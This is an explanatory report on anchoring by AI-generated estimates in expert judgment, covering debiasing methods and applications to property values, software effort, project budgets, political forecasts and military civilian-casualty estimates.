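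These students gave verdicts rather than numbers, so the lesson for AI estimates is tentative. The warning "the system used prices from before the shortage" will probably work better than "policy forbids using this figure", because it gives the official a reason to doubt the number. But an organisation that wants its experts to ignore an AI estimate would do better not to show it to them.

### What the pooled results cover

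The larger reviews seem more encouraging. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller effects in studies that used debiasing interventions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied debiasing and other study features experimentally, and reports that debiasing reduced anchoring.

Both projects group warnings with other "debiasing" methods, such as listing reasons against the anchor, so their results can't show that warnings in particular work. Bystranowski and colleagues took a similar view of the legal evidence. In a passage that Palo Alto University quotes, they said that debiasing seemed to help but that the data were too scarce to base policy on.

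The metastudy gives clearer results on two other simple measures. Paying people for accuracy had little or no effect on anchoring, even though anchoring was weaker in published studies that offered incentives than in those that didn't. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate also had little effect, so moving an AI estimate to a separate screen may not help much.

A safeguard that works on arbitrary anchors can make experts less accurate when the number is a good AI estimate. For example, a warning might lead experts to give every AI estimate half as much weight, including the accurate ones.

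### Accuracy information and systems that withhold answers

Information about accuracy should avoid this problem, because it can justify moving either more or less toward the AI's estimate. But in the best test on experts who gave numerical answers, by Pálfi and colleagues, reading about the cancer risk calculator's accuracy made no clear difference to general practitioners.

An accuracy figure may be hard to use by itself, because few people know their own typical error to compare it with, and an average can hide the kinds of programme on which the system does badly. Showing people which features the algorithm used helped more in online demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

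An AI system can also withhold an estimate that is likely to be wrong. Suppose an official's typical error is 100 million. The AI's is 50 million on four fifths of programmes and 200 million on the rest, and its errors are unrelated to the official's. The official should then give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, or 0.5 throughout if they can't tell the groups apart. If the system withholds the worse estimates, the official can give the others a weight of 0.8. But the official then gets no help with the remaining programmes, where the AI's estimates still deserved a weight of 0.2.

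People also react when an AI withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had online participants make a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some decisions, and the second group learned that it advised selectively. Selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves experts and tended to lower it among those who didn't. The self-rated experts also found selective advice less burdensome, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views.

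The participants were not professionals, and the study mainly measured whether they accepted advice, not how far a numerical estimate moved. The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups. The self-rated experts became more receptive even though withholding some advice had not improved the rest. This was harmless here because all the advice was sound, but a system that withholds the wrong estimates could gain trust it doesn't deserve.

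### Writing down an estimate first

An AI's estimate cannot influence one that the expert has already recorded. Reading the evidence before seeing the AI's estimate may also weaken anchoring. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 online participants questions such as the length of the Nile. Some saw an anchor before the background information and others saw it afterwards. The average distance between estimate and anchor, as a share of the distance between the anchor and the true value, was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last, so estimates stayed closer to the anchor when participants saw it first.

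If a programme really costs 400 million and the anchor is 1,000 million, those averages correspond to estimates of 694 and 592 million. Wu and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.52, although their averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8. Either way, the anchor still had considerable influence when it came last. The participants were not experts and didn't write down a first estimate, so the experiment supports only the advice to read the evidence before opening the AI's file.

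Recording a first estimate has a cost, since the official may defend it and give a good AI estimate too little weight. The main benefit may come later, when the organisation learns what the programmes actually cost. Here are four finished programmes, in millions of dollars:

| Programme | Unaided estimate | AI estimate | Final estimate | Actual cost | Weight on the AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
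| A | 400 | 500 | 420 | 520 | 0.2 |
| B | 600 | 500 | 560 | 540 | 0.4 |
| C | 300 | 500 | 360 | 400 | 0.3 |
| D | 700 | 600 | 670 | 660 | 0.3 |

For programme A, the two estimates were 100 million apart and the official moved 20 million of that distance, a weight of 0.2. The average weight over the four programmes is 0.3.

To find the single weight that would have worked best, the organisation multiplies two gaps for each programme: the actual cost minus the unaided estimate, and the AI estimate minus the unaided estimate. The products are 12,000, 6,000, 20,000 and 4,000, which add up to 42,000. The squares of the second gap add up to 70,000. The best weight is 42,000 ÷ 70,000 = 0.6, so the officials moved only half as far towards the AI estimates as they should have.

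The average error was 80 million for the unaided estimates and 42.5 million for the final ones. A weight of 0.6 on the AI's estimate for every programme would have reduced the error to 25 million. If a stern warning about anchoring had cut the officials' weight to 0.1, the AI would have influenced them less, but their average error would have risen to 67.5 million.

Without the column of unaided estimates, the organisation could see only that its officials' final estimates usually differed from the AI's, and might not know whether to tell them to trust it more or less. A real decision would need many more than four programmes, because the best weight looks better on the cases used to find it than on new ones. The organisation should therefore also check the weight on programmes not used to find it. It would also have to keep the officials' first estimates out of the AI system's prompt, or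 the AI's answers might partly repeat them.

### Listing reasons against the figure

An organisation can ask people to write down why a number might be wrong instead of warning them about it. This technique, known as "consider the opposite", should bring to mind evidence they overlooked because of the number. The official might list cheap contractors, recent buildings that need little work, and a smaller programme that cost half as much.

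The idea of searching for contrary evidence came partly from the selective accessibility theory of anchoring, but such a search could help whatever causes anchoring. A survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom found that a brief version of this search reduced anchoring, although its effect seemed to depend on the context. These participants were more like the official than most study participants are, but the anchors did not come from an AI system.

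People can also find reasons against an accurate estimate. Evans and colleagues cite the psychologist Richard Larrick's warning that relying too heavily on the technique may make judgments less accurate. If the AI is right that a programme will cost 1,000 million, an official who lists only reasons for a lower figure will move away from the correct one. Asking for reasons on both sides, or for reasons why the official's own estimate might be wrong, would be less biased against the AI's estimate. An experiment in Swedish courts found a small benefit from listing reasons for and against, but only among professional judges. They were rating the relevance of a previous conviction, not estimating a quantity.

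### Adding a second estimate

A second number might offset the first. Criminal trials offer a natural test, because the prosecution and defence often ask for different sentences. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students the file of a man who had killed another with a bottle in a bar. The students read both sides' demands, in one order or the other, and then passed sentence. All figures are in months, with the standard deviation of the sentences in brackets:

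| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 (14.1) | 87.9 (21.1) |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 (26.7) | 102.6 (26.3) |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 (30.9) | 85.8 (28.4) |

Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months raised sentences by about 14 months, and lowering the defence's demand by 48 months then reduced them by about 18. The order made no difference. So an extreme number on one side can offset an extreme number on the other, at least on average.

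However, individual sentences varied much more in the last row than in the first, where the demands were closer together but had the same average of 90 months. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. The variation could also have grown if students considered both demands but weighted them differently. If one student gives the prosecution's demand a weight of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7, their sentences will differ by 12 months when the demands are 30 months apart and by about 50 months when they are 126 apart.

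A ministry that shows its officials both a high and a low AI estimate could likewise get budgets that are sensible on average but very uneven. The experiment had no group that saw only one demand, so it can't show how much the second demand weakened the effect of the first. The demands also weren't arbitrary, since law students might reasonably treat them as legal opinions.

The pooled legal results are no clearer on whether a competing number weakens an anchor. In comparisons with no anchor, the average effect was 0.40 when a competing number was present and 0.63 when the anchor stood alone. In comparisons of high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a competing number (1.18) than without one (0.84), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

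The second number will help more if it adds information that the first lacks. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest giving courts the average award in similar cases. The official could similarly be given the average final cost of similar programmes. A second AI system that draws on the same data as the first would add little.

### Asking for a range

An expert can also give a range of possible values, with a probability for each part. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 online participants about hotel prices in Rome. Participants first said whether the average price was higher or lower than either $134 or $546. Some then gave a single estimate of the average, while others described how the prices were distributed.

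The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 2.4 times as large for single estimates as for averages calculated from the distributions. If the same ratio applied to budgets, two AI estimates that moved officials' single figures 240 million apart would move the averages of their distributions 100 million apart. Holm and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect for distributions, partly because a distribution takes more thought and looks less like the anchor.

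But both the high and the low anchor also made people's distributions narrower than those of people who saw no anchor, and the distributions tended to lean toward the anchor. An official who describes a range after seeing an AI estimate may therefore leave out outcomes they would otherwise have considered. This is a serious drawback if the ministry uses the range to set a reserve for cost overruns.

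The method also takes more time. Participants had to learn what a distribution was and answer questions correctly before they could begin. Forecasting experts would need less help, but the study didn't test them. The study doesn't show that asking for just a minimum and a maximum would reduce anchoring in the same way.

### Decision aids

Evans and colleagues tested a spreadsheet that combined several safeguards against anchoring. They asked 42 South African valuers and 46 students to value a fictional office building in Cape Town, and told everyone that the owner expected to sell for 11 million rand. Some participants used a basic spreadsheet that only did the calculations. The others used one that guided them through each step, displayed comparable market data and flagged implausible entries. At the end, it explained anchoring and let them adjust their valuation with a slider.

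The valuations varied slightly less with the guided version (a standard deviation of 1.98 million rand, compared with 2.16 million), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.89). The results for the valuers alone were also inconclusive.

After seeing the warning at the end, 16 of 41 people changed their valuations, but nine of them moved toward the asking price. Only three of the 16 were professional valuers. Evans and colleagues suspect that the message confused people. They learned from it that they might have been anchored, but they may not have realised which number was the anchor or which way to move.

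This trial is a weak test of whether the software reduced anchoring. Everyone saw the same price, so the researchers couldn't calculate an anchoring index. Less variation isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a tool that made anchoring worse could also make the valuers agree more closely. If every valuer gives the asking price a weight of 0.4, for example, their valuations will vary only 60% as much as their unaided estimates would have. The average valuation was slightly nearer to the asking price with the guided version, at 13.37 million rand compared with 13.91 million, although that difference may also be due to chance.

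Evans and colleagues also describe earlier trials with mixed results. A system built by George and colleagues did not reduce anchoring on a property's listing price. In a German trial by Lausberg and Dust, the model for the South African one, a guided spreadsheet gave more accurate and more consistent valuations than a basic one, but took longer to use. Tidwell and Gallimore gave valuers access to a commercial property database, which seemed to weaken the influence of an earlier expert's valuation. This fits the evidence that knowledge of the quantity being estimated reduces anchoring. A tool that makes good comparisons easy to find may reduce anchoring more than one that warns users about bias.

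### Combining the figures by formula

The organisation can also use a formula, rather than the expert, to produce the final estimate. The official records an estimate, the AI system produces another, and the formula combines them using a weight based on past programmes. The AI's number cannot influence the official's estimate because the official never revises it. In the worked case with four programmes, a formula with a weight of 0.6 would have been more accurate than the officials' own revisions, although the gain would be smaller on programmes that were not used to set the weight.

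A fixed weight, like the constant averaging that Balakrishnan and colleagues observed, doesn't adjust for what only the official knows, such as a contractor's bankruptcy. The official could report such news separately, so that someone can add its cost to the AI estimate before combining that estimate with the official's. Officials who know the formula may also exaggerate their first estimates to get the result they want. For example, if the AI estimate is 500 million and has a weight of 0.6, an official who wants a budget of 600 million can get it by entering 750 million.

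A formula also doesn't check whether its inputs are plausible, so a misplaced decimal in the AI estimate would go straight into the budget, where an official would probably have caught it. The organisation can guard against this by limiting how far apart the two estimates may be and sending any case that exceeds the limit to a second official who has seen neither number.

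## Estimates of cost, duration, probability and casualties

An organisation needs cases with known outcomes to calculate how much weight an AI estimate deserves. An outcome may become known within minutes or never. Experts who can't compare their estimates with outcomes may repeat the same anchored judgment for years without noticing.

| Estimate | When the true value appears | Why an error may stay hidden |
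|---|---|---|
| Property value | When the property sells | It may not sell for years, and the asking price can affect the sale price |
| Programme cost | When the final bills arrive | The budget can affect the spending |
| Project duration | When the work ends | The planners may have moved on to another project |
| Probability of an event | When the event happens or the deadline passes | A single outcome is consistent with almost any probability |
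| Civilian deaths from a strike | When someone counts them, if anyone can | The count may be late, disputed or missing |
| Acceptable number of civilian deaths | Never | There is no agreed correct number |

### Property values

Automated valuation models, which estimate a property's value from data on many others, are already common in housing. According to *A New Frontier of Valuation*, an industry report (Graham and Xiong, 2026), sellers use them for listing advice, lenders for low-risk mortgages, and owners of large portfolios to value many properties at once. They are much less common for commercial buildings and riskier home valuations, partly because critics object that nobody can see how a model reached its figure.

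AI can also influence a valuation without producing one. Graham and Xiong expect AI systems to forecast rents, vacancies and market yields for valuers who still write the final figure. Suppose a building earns 1 million dollars a year after costs. A valuer who expects buyers to want a yield of 6% divides the income by 0.06 and gets 16.7 million dollars. If an AI system forecasts a yield of 5% and the valuer gives that forecast a weight of 0.4, the valuer's yield falls to 5.6% and the value rises by 7%, to 17.9 million. A rule against showing valuers an automated valuation would not have prevented this, because the AI system supplied only a yield.

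In the experiments on property professionals, the anchors were listing prices, proposed prices or another valuer's opinion. Professionals might give an automated valuation more weight than these, because it draws on many sales, or less, because no one has inspected the building. *Artificial Intelligence or the others?* (Escobar Magaña, 2023) compared AI and human advice on the value of a company about to go public, and found signs of anchoring. But it was a questionnaire study for a master's thesis, so it is weak evidence about how professional analysts behave.

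A sale eventually tests a valuation, but the valuation can influence the sale price. If a seller sets the asking price from an automated valuation, buyers and appraisers may move toward that price, and the sale will then seem to confirm the model. A refinanced home may not sell for a decade, and by then any gap between the valuation and the price could be due to changes in the market.

### Software estimates

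Software firms usually estimate a job in work-hours before they agree to do it. A client or manager often mentions a figure first, and an AI system can now also supply one. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, have studied how such figures affect working professionals, though their anchors did not come from AI.

The psychologist Erik Løhre ran several experiments with 381 professional developers in total. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of them. In one, developers first considered whether a searchable library system would take less than 10 hours. They estimated about 30 hours, compared with about 60 from developers who saw no number. In the other, developers considered whether a map application would take less than 1,000 hours. Nearly all thought it would, yet their estimates averaged 160 hours, compared with 40 in the control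 group.

The 10-hour anchor moved estimates 60% of the way from the control group's figure, but the 1,000-hour anchor moved them only 12.5% of the way, which was still enough to quadruple the estimate. A client who accepted that estimate would have budgeted for three extra weeks of work because of a number the developers considered far too high. The two jobs were different, so the experiments don't show that high anchors generally have more effect than low ones.

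In *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (Løhre and Jørgensen, 2016), people with longer careers in software moved less toward the anchor, but even the most experienced were significantly anchored.

*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) similarly found that teaching developers about biases in judgment reduced anchoring, mainly on high numbers, but did not remove it. Because the teaching also cut the variance of the estimates to a third, the effect size would rise even if the gap in hours between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups shrank by 30%.

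The wording of a question can also introduce a number. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared the usual request, how many hours a job needs, with asking how much a team could complete in a given number of hours. Software professionals gave much lower estimates for the same work when asked the second way. Two further studies suggested that this was a form of anchoring. A manager who takes a 40-hour slot from an AI-generated schedule and asks a team what will fit into it could get similarly low estimates, even if no one presented the 40 hours as an estimate.

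These effects may be smaller when real business is at stake. Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects. Some companies received the original specification, and others received a version altered in one of several ways, such as by adding the client's unrealistic hopes for a low cost or the small effort spent on the old system. The effects were much smaller than in laboratory studies. In a review of the experiment, *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Aranda (2011) notes that most of the effects seemed to be present but were often too weak to reach statistical significance.

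The companies had been told that accurate estimates might bring them more work, which could have made them careful, but paying people for accuracy has done little to reduce anchoring in other studies. Another possible reason is that the misleading details were scattered through a long specification, whereas Løhre's developers had to answer a question about the anchor. The companies also had good reason to discount a client's hopes, since clients want low prices. They would have no such obvious reason to discount an AI estimate, so the field experiment is better evidence about stray numbers in a file than about a figure a company requests from an AI system.

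### Repeating a task without feedback

*Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) tested whether people correct an anchored estimate once they have done the work. In a Sydney laboratory, 93 participants judged whether statements such as "47 is greater than 62" were true or false, continuing until they had given 400 correct answers. They did this three times, and each time they first estimated how long it would take. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates and for fast, correct work, but hid all the clocks and never told them how long they had taken.

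Before the first round only, one group said whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, and another answered the same question about 20 minutes. A control group got no such question. The table gives average times in minutes, with the anchoring index calculated from them:

| Round | Estimate after 3-minute anchor | Estimate with no anchor | Estimate after 20-minute anchor | Actual time, all groups | Anchoring index |
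|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 0.25 |

The anchors still separated the two groups' estimates in the third round, after everyone had done the task twice without feedback, but experience evidently weakened their effect. Lorko and colleagues say the effect diminished only slightly, which understates the change, since the gap between the groups fell by almost half. By the third round, the low-anchor group no longer differed significantly from the control group.

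The anchors also affected participants' memories. After the last round, the researchers asked how long it had taken. The groups had worked for about the same time, but people who had seen the 3-minute anchor remembered a shorter time than the control group, and people who had seen the 20-minute anchor remembered a longer one. An expert who checks an old estimate against memory may therefore be relying on a memory that the same anchor has distorted.

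The effect may persist partly because people want to be consistent. Even in the control group, people's later estimates stayed close to their first ones. An analyst who moves toward an AI's figure on one project may therefore treat the result as their own benchmark for the next, even if the organisation has stopped using the AI by then.

The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, but an anchor's effect can last longer. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) asked people to compare their beliefs about the economy and about charitable giving with randomly assigned numbers. They questioned 895 of these people again, starting five days after the experiment ended, and the numbers still had a detectable influence.

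Real planners often get little more feedback than the participants in Sydney did. In an earlier version of their paper, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018) point out that large projects last for years and that planners often move to another project before the current one ends. Organisations also blame delays on the weather or unforeseen events, so a planner may never learn that the original estimate was poor.

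Written records can show how long past work took when people can't remember accurately. In the Sydney data, the average time of completed rounds predicted later times better than people's own estimates did, whether or not they had seen an anchor. Lorko and colleagues also cite an experiment in which merely prompting people to assess their own past accuracy reduced later errors. An official could do both by looking up how long the last ten programmes took before opening the AI's estimate of the next one.

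### Budgets that affect the final cost

Feedback can also mislead when the estimate changes the outcome. Suppose an official would have budgeted 400 million dollars to insulate 40,000 homes, and contractors would have done the work for that amount. The AI estimates 1,000 million, the official gives it a weight of 0.4, and the ministry approves 640 million. Contractors learn the budget and bid higher, managers add features, and the programme costs 620 million.

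The estimate now looks excellent in the records, wrong by only 20 million. If the ministry uses these records to calculate the best weight for the AI's figure, it gets (620 − 400) ÷ (1,000 − 400), or about 0.37. Yet the AI's figure deserved no weight, because the programme would have cost 400 million without it. If the AI system later learns from the final cost, its next estimate will include the extra spending.

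An estimate that is too low can also seem to come true. If the AI's figure leads the ministry to approve only 320 million dollars, managers may insulate 32,000 homes instead of 40,000 and finish on budget. The cost per home would still be 10,000 dollars, so the ministry could find the mistake by comparing the number of homes insulated with the number planned. That check works less well for the inflated budget, where the cost per home has risen to 15,500 dollars. To detect that overestimate, the ministry would need costs from similar programmes whose budgets the AI had not influenced.

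The evidence that time estimates affect how long people spend on a task is mixed. Science Norway reports that people who estimate a longer time for a task generally spend longer on it. But they may have given long estimates because they knew they were slow or that the job was hard. Experiments that assign anchors at random avoid this problem. In the Sydney laboratory, the anchors did not significantly change how long people worked. Cornelius König had earlier found the same when people searched a catalogue after seeing an anchor of either 30 or 90 minutes.

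Those tasks were short, and the participants in Sydney earned more by finishing sooner. A contractor paid by the hour, or a department that loses whatever money it doesn't spend, has the opposite incentive. A high estimate could therefore plausibly raise public spending, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

### Probabilities of political events

Machines already supply probability estimates to judges, as risk scores, and to doctors, as clinical risk estimates. Governments also need probabilities for events such as elections, sanctions and wars. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies on geopolitical forecasts, funded by the American intelligence community's research agency. Participants gave a forecast, saw advice from people or an algorithm, and could then revise their forecast.

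Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, which also offered combined human and algorithmic advice, they preferred the combination for both subjects. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

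This fits the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, in which legal professionals' comments about algorithms poorly predicted how much they used an algorithm's advice. An agency that surveys its analysts about their trust in AI may therefore learn little about how much AI forecasts influence their judgments.

Feedback may change whether people prefer human or algorithmic forecasts, but studies conflict on the direction of the change. Harvey and De Baets (2025) review the conflict in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*. In studies where people made predictions from a set of clues, they preferred algorithmic forecasts until they learned the outcomes, and then preferred human ones. Studies where people extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales, found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suggest that the methods could explain the conflict, because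 the first kind of study asked people which forecast they preferred and the second measured how they used advice. Himmelstein and Budescu's results make this explanation more likely, since their participants' preferences did not correspond to their revisions.

It is also harder to judge a probability estimate from the outcome than a cost estimate. Suppose an analyst would have given a 20% chance of a coup, but sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 32%. If no coup happens, both 20% and 32% remain reasonable forecasts. Even if the true probability were 20% each time, it would take about 45 similar forecasts to distinguish the 12-point error clearly from chance, and about 700 to distinguish a 3-point error. Few analysts make that many comparable forecasts about coups.

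Acting on a forecast can also prevent the event it describes. If a government reinforces an embassy because of a high estimate of the risk of attack, and the attackers give up, the estimate will look like a false alarm. This is the reverse of the budget example, where acting on a wrong estimate makes it look right.

### Estimates of civilian deaths

Before a strike, military planners estimate how many civilians it may kill. Armed forces often use AI systems to help choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, according to research cited by HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank. The better-known systems mostly help with targeting instead. The American Maven system, which US forces reportedly used extensively in the war against Iran, helps identify targets, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems have helped recommend targets in Gaza. Public accounts of these systems therefore contain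 little information about how often officers see an AI's casualty estimate, or how much it changes their own.

A casualty estimate can determine how closely a strike is examined. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an American procedure in which a strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds a threshold, which varies with the place, period and mission. Suppose the threshold is 10, an analyst working alone would estimate 12 deaths, and an AI system estimates 4. If the analyst gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4 and their own a weight of 0.6, the final estimate will be 8.8, and the strike will no longer need high-level approval. If the AI was wrong, the strike will also skip a review that might have caught the error.

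Counting the dead afterwards could reveal such errors, but attackers may be unable to reach the site, and the two sides may disagree about who was a civilian. The legality of a strike also depends on what its planners expected. The rule quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* prohibits attacks that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A strike that kills 12 people after an estimate of 4 does not prove the estimate was unreasonable. A long series of strikes that killed three times as many people as expected would be strong evidence of a problem, but only if someone had recorded the estimates and the counts together.

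### West Point cadets and aircraft identification

Some evidence suggests that future officers are less easily misled by an algorithm than other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

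In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice rounds. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that it was still being tested. The public responded about equally to both descriptions.

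Military training may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. Their practice score was 77%, while the public's was 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can recognise the aircraft themselves have less reason to follow advice, but practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in the adjusted comparison.

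Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that 236 cadets would have seen. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have kept an answer that was already correct.

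The cadets chose between two labels and never estimated a number, so the experiment did not measure anchoring. They could also check the AI's advice against the shape of the wings and tail, whereas an officer who reads that a strike will probably kill four civilians has no comparable way to check that estimate.

### How many deaths are acceptable

Deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive requires a moral and legal judgment, not just a factual prediction. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people make that judgment. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios.

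The academics and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, which the laypeople did less well. But neither group of experts came close to agreeing on the numbers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones. The study also tested susceptibility to bias, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues later cited it as an example of research on anchoring in legal and moral choices. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response, argues that the disagreement alone casts serious doubt on whether such experts can offer practical guidance.

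The justified weight on an AI's figure can't be calculated when experts judge how many civilian deaths are acceptable, because there is no true value from which to measure error. Agreement between experts is not a good substitute for a true value. Suppose one officer would accept 5 civilian deaths and another 25, and both see an AI system's figure of 40. If each gives it a weight of 0.4, their answers become 19 and 31. The difference has fallen from 20 to 12, so their judgments look more consistent, but both officers now accept more deaths.

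Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that because the experts disagree, the law should focus on how a force reaches its decision and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. Under that approach, investigators would need to know what the officer had written before seeing any figure an AI system supplied.
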